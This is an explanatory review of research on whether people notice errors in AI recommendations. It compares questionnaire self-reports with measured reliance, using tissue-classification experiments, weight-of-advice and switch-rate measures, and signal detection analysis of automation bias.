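# Do people notice errors in AI recommendations? Self-reported awareness of advice use compared with measured behaviour

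## What does it mean to notice an AI's error, or to know that you relied on it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems often give people recommendations, which they can accept or reject. A recommendation (or advice) may be an answer, a label or an estimate, such as that a scan shows a tumour or that an applicant will repay a loan. Some recommendations are wrong. To study how people handle the wrong ones, researchers can collect self-reports by asking people afterwards, usually in a questionnaire, what they noticed and how much they relied on the AI. Researchers can also choose when the AI will be wrong and record what people do. The two kinds of evidence do not always agree, partly because "noticing" and "relying" can each mean several different things.

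### A tissue sample with the wrong label

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked volunteers to judge from images of simulated tissue samples whether patients had a fictitious disease, Lindsay Syndrome. Each image contained 2,500 cells, some dark pink and some light yellow. Half the volunteers learned that a sample with more dark cells than light ones meant the patient had the disease, and the other half learned the opposite rule. Volunteers in the assisted group also saw a coloured label above each sample, "positive" or "negative", which the researchers presented as an AI's recommendation. The researchers had actually written the labels themselves, without an AI, and made ten of the sixty wrong, always on samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

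A hypothetical volunteer reaches the thirty-first sample, in which light cells outnumber dark ones. The AI has wrongly labelled it "positive", and she presses "positive". She accepts three more of the ten wrong labels and rejects the other six. On the final questionnaire, she says that she detected errors in the AI's recommendations. Her record is plausible. In the second experiment, 58% of the assisted volunteers reported errors, yet the assisted group as a whole misclassified 35% of the wrongly labelled samples, compared with 6% among people who worked alone.

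Her answer is true but nearly useless for finding out what happened on sample 31, because noticing the AI's errors, or knowing that she relied on it, could mean at least five different things.

| | On sample 31 |
| --- | --- |
| General awareness of error | She knows that the AI is sometimes wrong |
| Error detection | She recognises, as she decides, that this label is wrong |
| Following the recommendation | She presses "positive" because the label reads "positive" |
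| Knowing that she followed it | She can say afterwards that the label settled her answer |
| Knowing what she would have decided without it | She can say that, alone, she would have pressed "negative" |

The volunteer can have general awareness before she sees the first sample, if somebody tells her that the AI makes mistakes, but she still won't know where they are. In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka describes students who worked through a simple flight simulation with an automated aid. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. On average they guessed that about 82% of the aid's directives were correct, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts a case from the 2003 Iraq War, in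 which the US Army's Patriot missile system classified friendly aircraft as threats. Its operators complied, although they had seen that some of the displays were incorrect, and three aircrew died.

Detection concerns one recommendation at one moment. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring an AI as a signal detection task. The overseer looks for cues that something is wrong, and may miss them because the interface is poor, time is short or their attention lapses. In the tissue task, the cue is the majority of light cells, which is on the screen the whole time. Our volunteer can still miss it by reading the label without comparing it with the cells.

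Six times the volunteer noticed that a label was wrong and overruled it. But a person can also see the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway, which Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias. They call it weak when people follow the machine without looking at evidence within easy reach. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, suggest that people may follow advice against their own judgement to avoid conflict, or to avoid blame for a mistake made by overruling the AI. The experiment's record would look the same in the weak and strong cases, since in both the volunteer presses "positive" on sample 31. Her own account could help tell them apart, if somebody asks her about that sample.

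A volunteer who pressed the button matching the label followed it only if the label helped cause her choice, and she may not know that it did. The label and sample appeared together, so she never formed an opinion of her own to compare with the advice. She may have glanced at the label, looked at the cells with "positive" already in mind, and believed that her answer came from the image alone.

Pilots may not always know when they have relied on a false automated warning. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulator trials in which a cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all of them shut down an engine because of the false message, then wrote on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.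 This answer doesn't show whether they knew what they had acted on, since a pilot can state a rule while knowing he has just broken it. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) studied pilots trained on computerised flight decks in scenarios where the automation could mislead them. It found that when the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who falsely remembers a second sign of fire would sincerely deny that he relied on the message alone.

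Finally, suppose the volunteer does know that she went along with the AI. Assume that she classified all fifty correctly labelled samples correctly. With the four wrong labels she accepted, her answers then matched the label on 54 of the 60 samples. "I mostly agreed with it" would be accurate, but it would be a poor measure of the AI's influence, because people working alone also got nearly all of those fifty right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that agreement with an AI does not by itself show how the advice influenced anyone. To know that, the volunteer would need to know what she would have pressed with no label on the screen. This would be a counterfactual report, and she could not give it from memory alone because she never made that decision. The 6% error rate of the people who worked alone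 makes it very likely that she would have got sample 31 right, but that is an inference from other people's answers, since neither she nor the researchers observed what she would have answered without the label.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is conduct

Measured reliance is how much a person's decisions move toward, or agree with, the AI's recommendation because the AI gave it. Overreliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, as on sample 31, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. Both terms describe what a person did without explaining why.

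Automation bias is a possible explanation, though writers also use the term for the errors themselves. Mosier and colleagues (1998) defined it as using the machine's cues as a shortcut in place of vigilantly seeking and weighing information. This leads to errors of commission, where people do something wrong because the machine prompted it, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because it gave no prompt. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) uses a looser and now common definition, the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. Jovchevski and colleagues add the condition that the person could have consulted contrary evidence. Under this condition, a pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows automation bias if the instruments show visible discrepancies, but has only received bad information if nothing contradicts the instruction.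 In the tissue task, participants can consult contrary evidence whenever a label is wrong.

Trust is harder to define, and much of the confusion in this field comes from using the word for both an attitude and a behaviour. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, gives the standard definition of trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour. Lee and See borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Other factors can therefore intervene between trust and reliance. An operator may trust the automation but lack the time to engage it, or find it more trouble than it is worth. Workload and confidence in one's own ability also matter. A volunteer who trusts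 the tissue AI may still check every sample because counting colours is easy, while one who distrusts it may be tired by the fiftieth image and follow whatever label it gives.

According to Lee and See, people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not, but not always. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (XAI, or explainable AI, is research on making AI decisions understandable to people), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. They also show how easily researchers conflate trust with reliance. Lai and Tan, studying how people spot fake hotel reviews, did not ask participants about trust but defined it as the percentage of cases in which a person relied on the machine's prediction. Cheng and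 colleagues measured trust in a university admissions algorithm with a survey scale.

A trust rating by itself doesn't show whether someone knows how much she relied on an AI. Suppose the volunteer rates her trust in the AI at 3 out of 9 and then follows four wrong labels. She has not contradicted herself or misreported anything, because the question was about her attitude, while her choices about the labels show what she did. If she had instead rated how far she followed the AI's recommendations at 3 out of 9, her answer could be compared with her behaviour, but somebody would still have to decide how many accepted labels a 3 stands for.

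### The usual experiment

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that share a design older than current AI. Researchers choose a task whose correct answers they know and teach it to the participants. In the tissue experiments, volunteers who classified fewer than five of six practice samples correctly had to repeat the practice, and the researchers excluded anyone who fell short a second time from the analysis. After the training, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI, and both groups see the same items.

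The researcher also controls the AI's mistakes. A wrong-advice trial is a decision on which she knows the recommendation is wrong, and she sets how many of these there are and roughly when they occur. In their first experiment, Vicente and Matute kept wrong labels out of the first ten trials so that volunteers would have some reason to trust the AI before it made errors. Researchers need wrong-advice trials to distinguish volunteers who check the label from those who copy it, because both give the same answer when the label is correct.

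Without an unassisted group, though, an error on a wrong-advice trial is ambiguous. The label may have misled the volunteer, or the sample may have been so hard that she would have got it wrong anyway. People who classify the same sample with no label show how hard it is, and the difference between the groups is the part that the advice accounts for. This comparison requires a task in which both groups can make the same error. Skitka's flight simulation had one hundred events, and the aid failed to give a prompt it should have given on six of them. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, and students without it missed 0.18. No such comparison was possible for the six wrong directives, because students without the aid had no directive to follow. The comparison is possible in the tissue task because people can press the wrong button with or without a label.

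Volunteers answer a questionnaire at the end of the experiment. In 2023, Vicente and Matute asked them how helpful and accurate they had found the AI, and how much they trusted it on a scale from 1 to 9. From the second experiment on, they also asked whether the volunteers had based their answers on the AI's recommendations and whether they had detected any errors in those recommendations. The 2026 experiments also asked for an estimate of the AI's error rate as a percentage. Another question, used to check that people understood the set-up, asks whether the AI gave them recommendations. In the last of the 2026 experiments, about 2% of the assisted volunteers answered that the AI had not been connected, and about 5% of the unassisted ones answered that it had. A few people can therefore be expected to answer wrongly even when asked whether there was an AI.

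This plan is limited in two ways. Participants answer the questionnaire once about all sixty decisions, so someone who reports detecting errors may have caught one or ten, and the answer cannot be linked to a particular case such as sample 31. The task is also very easy, as Vicente and Matute acknowledge. This helps the measurement because difficulty is unlikely to explain the errors, but it makes the task very different from work in which an overseer cannot find the right answer by looking more carefully at the screen.

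### Why compare the two

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems as a safeguard against bad decisions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* explains that the Act also obliges the providers of those systems to enable awareness of automation bias. Awareness is the first row of the table above, but the safeguard works only if the overseer also detects the particular error and acts on it. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), research on whether human oversight succeeds is mixed.

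The easiest way to find out whether overseers catch errors is to ask them. Researchers have often done something similar. Raees and Papangelis observe that studies of people deciding with AI have mostly used measures of trust to assess how people use these systems in practice. If an organisation gave its staff the tissue questionnaire, our volunteer would report that she had noticed the AI's mistakes. To learn about the four she let through, the organisation would have to know which labels were wrong and check what she pressed.

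## How is reliance on AI advice measured from what people do?

To measure how much a participant relied on an AI's advice, researchers need to know what the participant would have answered without it. They can estimate this from how other people answer the same items without the AI, or they can ask the participant for an answer before showing the advice.

### Comparing with people who work alone

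The simplest measure is the share of wrong recommendations that people with the AI accept, minus the share of the same items that the unassisted group gets wrong. In the second tissue experiment this was 35% minus 6%, or 29 percentage points.

The subtraction is simple because the tissue task has only two possible answers, so anyone who misclassifies a sample that the AI labelled wrongly has given the AI's answer. With five possible diagnoses, an unassisted doctor can choose a different wrong diagnosis from the AI's, so the figure to subtract is the share of unassisted doctors who choose the same wrong diagnosis that the AI recommended to the assisted doctors.

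The result describes the group as a whole. At a 6% error rate, the volunteer would probably have misclassified at most one of the ten wrongly labelled samples on her own. She misclassified four, so the labels probably caused most of those errors. But the subtraction can't show which ones, and she may just be unusually bad at comparing colours.

### Asking for an answer first

To measure one person's reliance, researchers usually ask for a first answer, show the advice and let the person revise. The design comes from older research on how people take advice from each other. When the answers are numbers, a common measure is the weight of advice:

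weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Someone who first estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 50 has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1.

Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?*, used this measure with 87 students in Osaka. The students estimated what percentage of each news article a human had written, saw an estimate from either ChatGPT or another student, and could then revise their own. On average, they gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.592 and other students' advice a weight of 0.326, although the two sources were almost equally accurate.

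The formula works badly when the advice is close to the first answer. If the two are equal, it divides by zero, and Fu and Hanaki dropped 116 of 2,610 observations for this reason. If the first answer is 58 and the advice is 60, a person who reconsiders and answers 66 gets a weight of 4. Averages can also mislead, since an average of 0.5 may mean that everyone moved halfway to the advice or that half the people copied it and half ignored it. Fu and Hanaki therefore also analysed separately whether students moved at all and, if so, how far. Students were more likely to move when the advice was further from their first estimate, but they moved a smaller fraction of the distance.

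A diagnosis of "tumour" or "no tumour" has no halfway point, so researchers count how often people switch answers after seeing the advice. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans, gives a first answer on each, sees an AI's recommendation and answers again. Her first answer is right on 70 scans, and the AI is right on 80.

| First answer | AI's recommendation | Scans | What she does next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
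| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps her answer on all 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches to the AI's answer on 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Switches to the AI's answer on 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer on all 10 |

The radiologist's final answers match the AI's on 85 of 100 scans, an agreement rate of 85%, but 70 of those would have matched without the AI. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which a person switches to the AI's answer; *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls it the switch fraction. The radiologist switched on 15 of 30 disagreements, so her switch rate is 0.5.

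The same 0.5 could come from fifteen good switches, or from five good ones and ten bad ones. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios that keep them apart. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the counts that go into each:

relative AI reliance = correct switches to the AI ÷ cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right

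relative self-reliance = correct refusals to switch ÷ cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong

The radiologist scores 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6 on relative AI reliance and 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7 on relative self-reliance. The two ratios need to be read together, because someone who copied every recommendation would score 1 and 0, and someone who ignored them all would score 0 and 1. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfake videos. When people's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they adopted the advice 34% of the time. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 80% of the time.

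Both ratios leave out the scans on which the first answer and the recommendation agreed. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these because, when the final answer is also the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. This is sensible for measuring influence, but it drops the ten scans on which the radiologist and the AI were both wrong, which would matter to an organisation worried about missed tumours. The older approach, which Raees and Papangelis call traditional, counts all ten as overreliance. That overstates the AI's influence, since she had made those errors before she saw its answer.

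The ratios also require enough cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's advice. People working alone on the tissue task are nearly always right, so a volunteer asked to answer before seeing the advice would make few errors for the AI to correct. Her relative AI reliance might be calculated from only one or two samples.

### Discernment and general suspicion

An overseer can catch many errors by rejecting many recommendations, right or wrong. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing how well people pick out a signal from noise, separates this from real discernment. Count each rejection of a wrong recommendation as a hit and each rejection of a right one as a false alarm. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a proposal for testing how well people work with AI, uses similar coding for people who check AI-assisted text, where a hit is a corrected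 error and a false alarm is a change to a true statement. The two rates give two numbers:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0, higher rates become positive and lower ones negative. If an overseer rejects 70% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.10) is −1.282, so her sensitivity is about 1.81 and her criterion about 0.38.

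The formulas assume that the overseer forms an impression of how wrong each recommendation looks. Wrong recommendations look worse on average than correct ones, and sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. She rejects any recommendation that looks worse than some threshold, and the criterion is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. If she becomes more suspicious, she lowers the threshold and rejects more recommendations, both wrong and correct. To catch more errors without rejecting more correct recommendations, she has to get better at telling the two apart.

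| | Rejects wrong advice | Rejects right advice | Sensitivity | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overseer A | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Overseer B | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Overseer C | 70% | 70% | 0 | −0.52 |

Overseer B catches more errors than A but is no better at recognising them. Overseer C catches as many as A by rejecting seven recommendations in ten, whether they are right or wrong. An experimenter who looked only at trials where the advice was wrong would rank B first and could not tell A from C.

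*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a study where the distinction matters. In it, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with help from an AI that was right on 75% of the listings. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, with explanations, and decided correctly more often (66.9% compared with 61.8%). The extra information mostly made people more willing to accept whatever the AI recommended, which improved their decisions because the AI was usually right. They followed right advice more often (77.4% compared with 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% compared with 43.8%). Those rates put sensitivity at 0.38 with the extra information and 0.31 without it, while the criterion was 0.56 with it and 0.31 without.

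Comparing criteria across studies takes care because studies can define a hit differently. Berger and colleagues count following right advice as the hit, which reverses the sign, so a positive criterion in their results means that people are reluctant to accept advice. The criterion also depends on which trials are included. Over all 100 scans, the radiologist rejected 7 of 20 wrong recommendations and 8 of 80 right ones, giving a criterion of 0.83, which makes her look far too accepting. If only the 30 disagreements are counted, she rejected 7 of 10 wrong recommendations and 8 of 20 right ones, and she looks slightly suspicious, with a criterion of −0.14.

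Rates of exactly 0 or 1 are also a problem because they make z infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each number of trials. The tissue volunteer rejected six of ten wrong labels and none of the fifty right ones, so her corrected rates are 6.5 ÷ 11 and 0.5 ÷ 51. Her sensitivity is about 2.56 and her criterion about 1.05, which describes someone who can tell wrong labels from right ones fairly well but rarely overrules a label. Neither number measures how much the labels influenced her. People who never saw the labels answered the wrongly labelled cases correctly 94% of the time, so her 60% is poor for such an easy task.

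### What a first answer changes

Asking people for a first answer can change how they use AI advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an experiment with law-school admission questions and numerical estimates, had participants answer alone before seeing the advice. The reasoning was that people who see the advice alongside the question have less reason to engage with the task, which can make overreliance artificially high. It is equally reasonable to worry that asking for a first answer makes reliance artificially low. Berger and colleagues found that people strongly tended to keep their first answer whether the AI was right or wrong. Pilots do not write down a diagnosis before a warning light comes on, so an experiment that requires a first answer may underestimate how much they would rely on the warning.

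In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw an algorithm's prediction from the start, while others made their own prediction first. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed the data and found that people who predicted first came closer to the best overall amount of reliance, but were slightly worse at choosing when to rely on the algorithm. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's, so most of these measurements describe people who had already committed to an answer.

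Giving a first answer may also affect how people respond to the questionnaire. Someone who typed 40 and then changed it to 50 has seen her answer change. The tissue volunteer gave no first answer, so she had no change to remember. Even if people in two-step experiments describe the AI's influence accurately, she might not have been able to.

### How much to rely, and when

People working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow it more. But researchers who look for the cause often find that people accepted wrong recommendations, which suggests that they should follow it less. To resolve this contradiction, Guo and colleagues propose a framework that separates how often people follow the AI from whether they follow it in the right cases.

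The framework defines reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when its recommendation differs from her own. It then compares her score with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and the same two answers and makes the best possible choice between them. Suppose the radiologist earns one point per correct scan, and each scan contains enough information for an ideal reader to settle any disagreement between her and the AI.

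| | Correct scans |
| --- | --- |
| Always following the AI | 80 |
| Ideal reader, switching on 20 of the 30 disagreements | 90 |
| Ideal reader limited to 15 switches, as many as the radiologist made | 85 |
| The radiologist | 79 |

The radiologist falls 11 points short of the ideal. She loses 5 points because she switches too seldom (90 − 85) and 6 because she switches on some of the wrong scans (85 − 79). The framework's terms for these losses are reliance loss and discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the 10 points that an ideal reader gains over following the AI, giving 0.5 and 0.6. Persuading her to follow the AI more often could recover at most the 5 points of reliance loss.

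The framework also changes what "over-reliance" means. The radiologist ended up with the AI's wrong answer on 13 scans, each of which counts as over-reliance in the usual sense. But under the framework she under-relies on the AI, because she followed it on half of the disagreements when the ideal was two thirds.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this barely hurt their performance. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance far more, so a general warning to trust the AI less would probably not have helped much.

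The size of each loss depends on how well the ideal decision-maker could do. When every case is a different text or image, the data can't show how often the AI is right on cases just like it. In their main calculations, Guo and colleagues therefore assume the ideal decision-maker knows which answer turned out to be right, which sets the standard as high as possible. They repeated the analysis with a more cautious estimate and reached the same conclusions. The framework also covers only choices between the person's answer and the AI's, so it can't measure reliance when someone moves from 40 to 50 after the AI advises 60.

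### Which question goes with which measure

Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review also asked participants for their own impressions. Nine asked about trust and eight about confidence in their decisions, while fewer asked about usefulness, mental effort or how well people understood the advice. The review lists no questions about whether people had noticed errors or how much the advice had influenced them. When researchers do ask these questions, the answers to each can be fairly compared with a behavioural measure.

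| Question | Fair comparison |
| --- | --- |
| Did you notice any errors? | Whether the person rejected at least one wrong recommendation |
| What percentage of the recommendations were wrong? | The AI's true error rate |
| How often did you follow the AI? | Agreement rate, or switch rate if the question is about disagreements |
| How much did the AI influence your answers? | Weight of advice or switch rate; without first answers, only the difference from the unassisted group |
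| What would you have answered without it? | The person's first answer, or unassisted people's answers to the same item |

When people say they notice errors in AI recommendations, their answer doesn't show how many they caught, so it can't be compared with a hit rate. A mismatch between what people report and what they do also proves little, since a person may notice an error and follow the advice anyway. To compare self-reports with sensitivity, researchers would have to ask people at each decision whether the recommendation is wrong, because only those answers can be scored as hits and false alarms.

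An estimated error rate is a belief about the AI, and it can differ from the override rate, the share of recommendations that a person rejects, without any confusion on her part. The tissue volunteer could correctly estimate that 17% of the labels were wrong but reject only 10% of the labels, because she knew roughly how many errors there were but could not identify them all.

Questions about how often people follow AI advice need exact wording. If asked how often she went along with the AI, the radiologist could truthfully say "85% of the time", counting all the scans, or "about half the time", counting only those on which she and the AI initially disagreed. A rating such as 6 out of 9 is even vaguer, so researchers can check only whether people who give higher ratings also follow the AI more. The result also depends on which behaviour they compare with the ratings. In *Enhancing Understanding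 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a scale of subjective reliance correlated more strongly with following the AI's advice (0.425) than with using its explanations (0.26).

When people say AI advice influenced them, they are making a claim about cause. The agreement rate is the wrong measure to compare with that claim, because people can agree with advice that didn't change their decision. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, addresses this by separately recording people's opinion of the AI, whether they recognised its influence and how their decisions changed.

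The counterfactual question is the hardest to check. If the experiment recorded a first answer, the question mostly tests whether the person remembers it. If not, researchers can check the reports only in aggregate. In the tissue experiment, volunteers' error rate was 35% with the labels and 6% without. If the experimenters had asked about every wrong label that volunteers accepted, about 29 of every 35 accurate reports would have been "I would have pressed the other button".

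## Do people notice that an AI makes mistakes, and does noticing stop them following it?

In five experiments with the tissue task, between 58% and 93% of people who had worked with the AI said, when asked, that they had detected errors in its recommendations. The same groups accepted between 17% and 37% of the wrong recommendations, on samples that people working alone nearly always got right. Some of those who noticed errors must therefore have followed wrong recommendations, but the published results give only a minimum for how often.

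### An AI that is always wrong about one kind of sample

The samples came in six mixtures of dark and light cells, from 80% dark and 20% light to the reverse, with ten samples of each. In the 2023 study, the ten wrong labels were on the ten samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells. A volunteer who noticed that the label was wrong whenever light cells had a narrow majority could therefore have rejected all ten wrong labels. If the errors had been scattered at random, she would have had no such rule.

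In the first experiment of 2023, the 85 psychology students who worked with the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten wrongly labelled samples, compared with 0.69 for the 84 who worked alone. Vicente and Matute then added the questions about basing one's answers on the AI (rated from 1 to 9) and detecting errors (yes or no). *Herencia del sesgo* ("Inheritance of bias"), Vicente Holgado's 2024 doctoral thesis on the same experiments, says the questions were meant to show whether people followed the AI because they thought it was accurate, or followed it even when they had detected its errors.

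In the third experiment, all 197 volunteers classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it. Half used the AI first and half used it second. Of the volunteers, 80.7% said they had detected errors, up from 58% in the second experiment. When using the AI, they misclassified 37% of the samples it labelled wrongly, whichever order they worked in. Those who began without the AI had misclassified only 7% of such samples before using it.

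People in the third experiment accepted just as many wrong labels as those in the second, who misclassified 35%, even though many more of them reported errors. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people stop following an AI once they know it makes mistakes. But the experiments also differed in other ways. Errors were easier to notice in the third, where ten of 40 labels were wrong, compared with ten of 60 in the second.

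The 58% may also be too low, because some volunteers didn't think they had received any recommendations and so were unlikely to report errors in them. Vicente Holgado reports that 24 of the 100 assisted volunteers in the second experiment said they had received none, although a coloured label had appeared above every sample. If all 24 answered "no" to the question about errors, then 58 of the other 76, about three quarters, answered "yes". Excluding the 24 did not change the main results on classification errors. For the third experiment, the researchers added screens announcing when the AI was on and when it was off.

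Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, gave the task to 86 medical students. Students with the AI misclassified 35% of the samples it labelled wrongly, compared with 1% for students without it. According to the thesis, which covers the same students, 80.6% of the assisted group reported that the AI made errors.

### Errors rose during the task

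If people notice errors, and noticing makes them stop following the AI, they should accept fewer wrong labels towards the end. The researchers compared errors on the first five and the last five of the ten wrongly labelled samples. In the second experiment of 2023, the assisted group made more errors on the last five. The same happened among the medical students and among the volunteers in the third experiment who started with the AI. Vicente Holgado remarks that if people detected errors, this does not seem to have reduced their use of the label in the second half.

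Some volunteers may have caught an error and stopped trusting the labels, while a larger number got bored and began to copy them. A group average would not show these opposite changes. Vicente and Matute suggest fatigue, habit and growing trust as possible reasons for the rise. Any of these could affect a person who has already seen a wrong label, particularly if the next several labels were right.

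### What happened when the AI was switched off

After the 60 samples in the second experiment of 2023, all participants classified 25 more without the AI. Those who had worked with it misclassified 18% of the samples with 40% dark cells, compared with 5% in the group that had never used it. In the third experiment, the error rate of the volunteers who started with the AI fell from 37% to 33% when they continued without it, but the fall was not significant. The medical students' error rate fell from 35% to 26%, while their unassisted classmates' rate stayed at 1%.

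The researchers also included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. Volunteers who had worked with the AI tended to give these the category that the AI had wrongly given to the similar 40% samples. In the second experiment they did so for 2.91 of the five on average, compared with 2.15 for people who had never had the AI. In the third, the averages were 3.72 and 2.65. Medical students who had used the AI chose that category 76% of the time, compared with 39% for those who had not.

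These later errors help to explain why somebody might notice that the AI is wrong and follow it anyway. Deferring to the AI to avoid conflict or blame can't explain them, because the AI was off and there was no recommendation to defer to. Vicente and Matute consider whether people needed time to start examining the samples properly again, or had learned a new rule from the labels. They point out that if people had only needed time, the errors should have faded over the unassisted trials, but in the third experiment the errors stayed high. The answers on the evenly mixed samples also suggest learning.

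A volunteer who has absorbed the AI's rule will no longer see a conflict between the label and the cells. She might catch a wrong label early on, come to accept later ones as correct, and truthfully report at the end that she had detected an error. But absorbing the rule can't fully explain why volunteers followed the AI. In the second experiment, the error rate fell by about half when the labels disappeared, so much of their tendency to follow the AI depended on having a label to read.

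People might also accept a doubtful "positive" on purpose, since sending a healthy patient for another test seems safer than missing a disease. In a 2026 experiment, volunteers made more errors when the AI's wrong label was "positive" than when it was "negative". Two further experiments tested this idea and found no significant effect.

### Warning people beforehand

If people follow an AI's mistakes because they don't know it can be wrong, warning them should help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this. Again, 10 of the 60 labels (16.7%) were wrong.

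In the first experiment, 175 students in Spain worked with the AI. One group read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. The second experiment used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and can make wrong recommendations. The third repeated the second and added a group that read the warning but worked without the AI. The AI was wrong on the samples with 40% dark cells in the first experiment and on those with 60% in the other two.

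The table gives the results. The classification figures for the second experiment are averages of two equal-sized subgroups, one with wrong "positive" labels and one with wrong "negative" labels. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Experiment and group | Misclassified wrongly labelled samples | Misclassified such samples with the AI off | Said they had detected errors | Estimated share of labels that were wrong |
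| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, told nothing | 29% | 19% | – | 22.3% |
| First, told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% | – | 35% |
| First, told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | – | 27.3% |
| Second, no warning | 30% | 28% | 81.6% | 20.5% |
| Second, warning | 17% | 14% | 93% | 24.4% |
| Third, no warning | 35% | 24% | 81.25% | 19.3% |
| Third, warning | 32% | 15% | 84.85% | 20% |
| Third, warning but no AI | 4% | 6% | – | – |

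The warnings helped in the first two experiments. Students who read that 20% of the labels were wrong made fewer errors than students who read no warning, though the difference was significant only on the last five wrong labels. The unwarned students made more errors as the task went on, while the others stayed about as careful as at the start. Telling students that 80% of the labels were correct, which is the same fact, made no significant difference. In the second experiment, the general warning cut errors from about 30% to 17%.

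Warned volunteers in the second experiment became better at telling wrong labels from right ones. They overruled between 1% and 2% of the correct labels, about the same as the unwarned volunteers. Spotting a wrong label is easier here than spotting an error in most jobs, because a suspicious volunteer only has to look at the cells. When the right answer is harder to find, a warning may make people reject good advice. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

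In the third experiment, the warning did not significantly reduce errors while the AI was on. Warned volunteers misclassified 32% of the wrongly labelled samples and unwarned volunteers 35%, while people who read the same warning and worked alone misclassified 4%. The researchers argue that the warning still protected people once the AI was off, because the warned group then no longer differed significantly from the people who had worked alone, while the unwarned group did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. The second experiment is better evidence that a warning can protect later decisions.

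In the second experiment, the warning significantly raised the share of people who said they had detected errors by the AI, from 81.6% to 93%. The people who were warned may have checked the samples more carefully, as their own lower error rate suggests. They may also have said yes partly because they had just read that AI systems make errors. In the third experiment, the warning hardly changed either the share who reported AI errors or people's own error rate.

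More than 80% of the unwarned volunteers in both experiments said they had noticed errors, so not knowing that the AI could be wrong was probably not the main reason they accepted wrong labels. Most people would learn that the AI makes mistakes without a warning, though with one they know before the first wrong label appears.

### How often did people who noticed errors follow wrong labels?

Neither paper reports whether people who said they had detected the AI's errors made fewer errors themselves than people who said they had not. The published figures still set a minimum for how many errors the first group made, because the second group was too small to have made them all.

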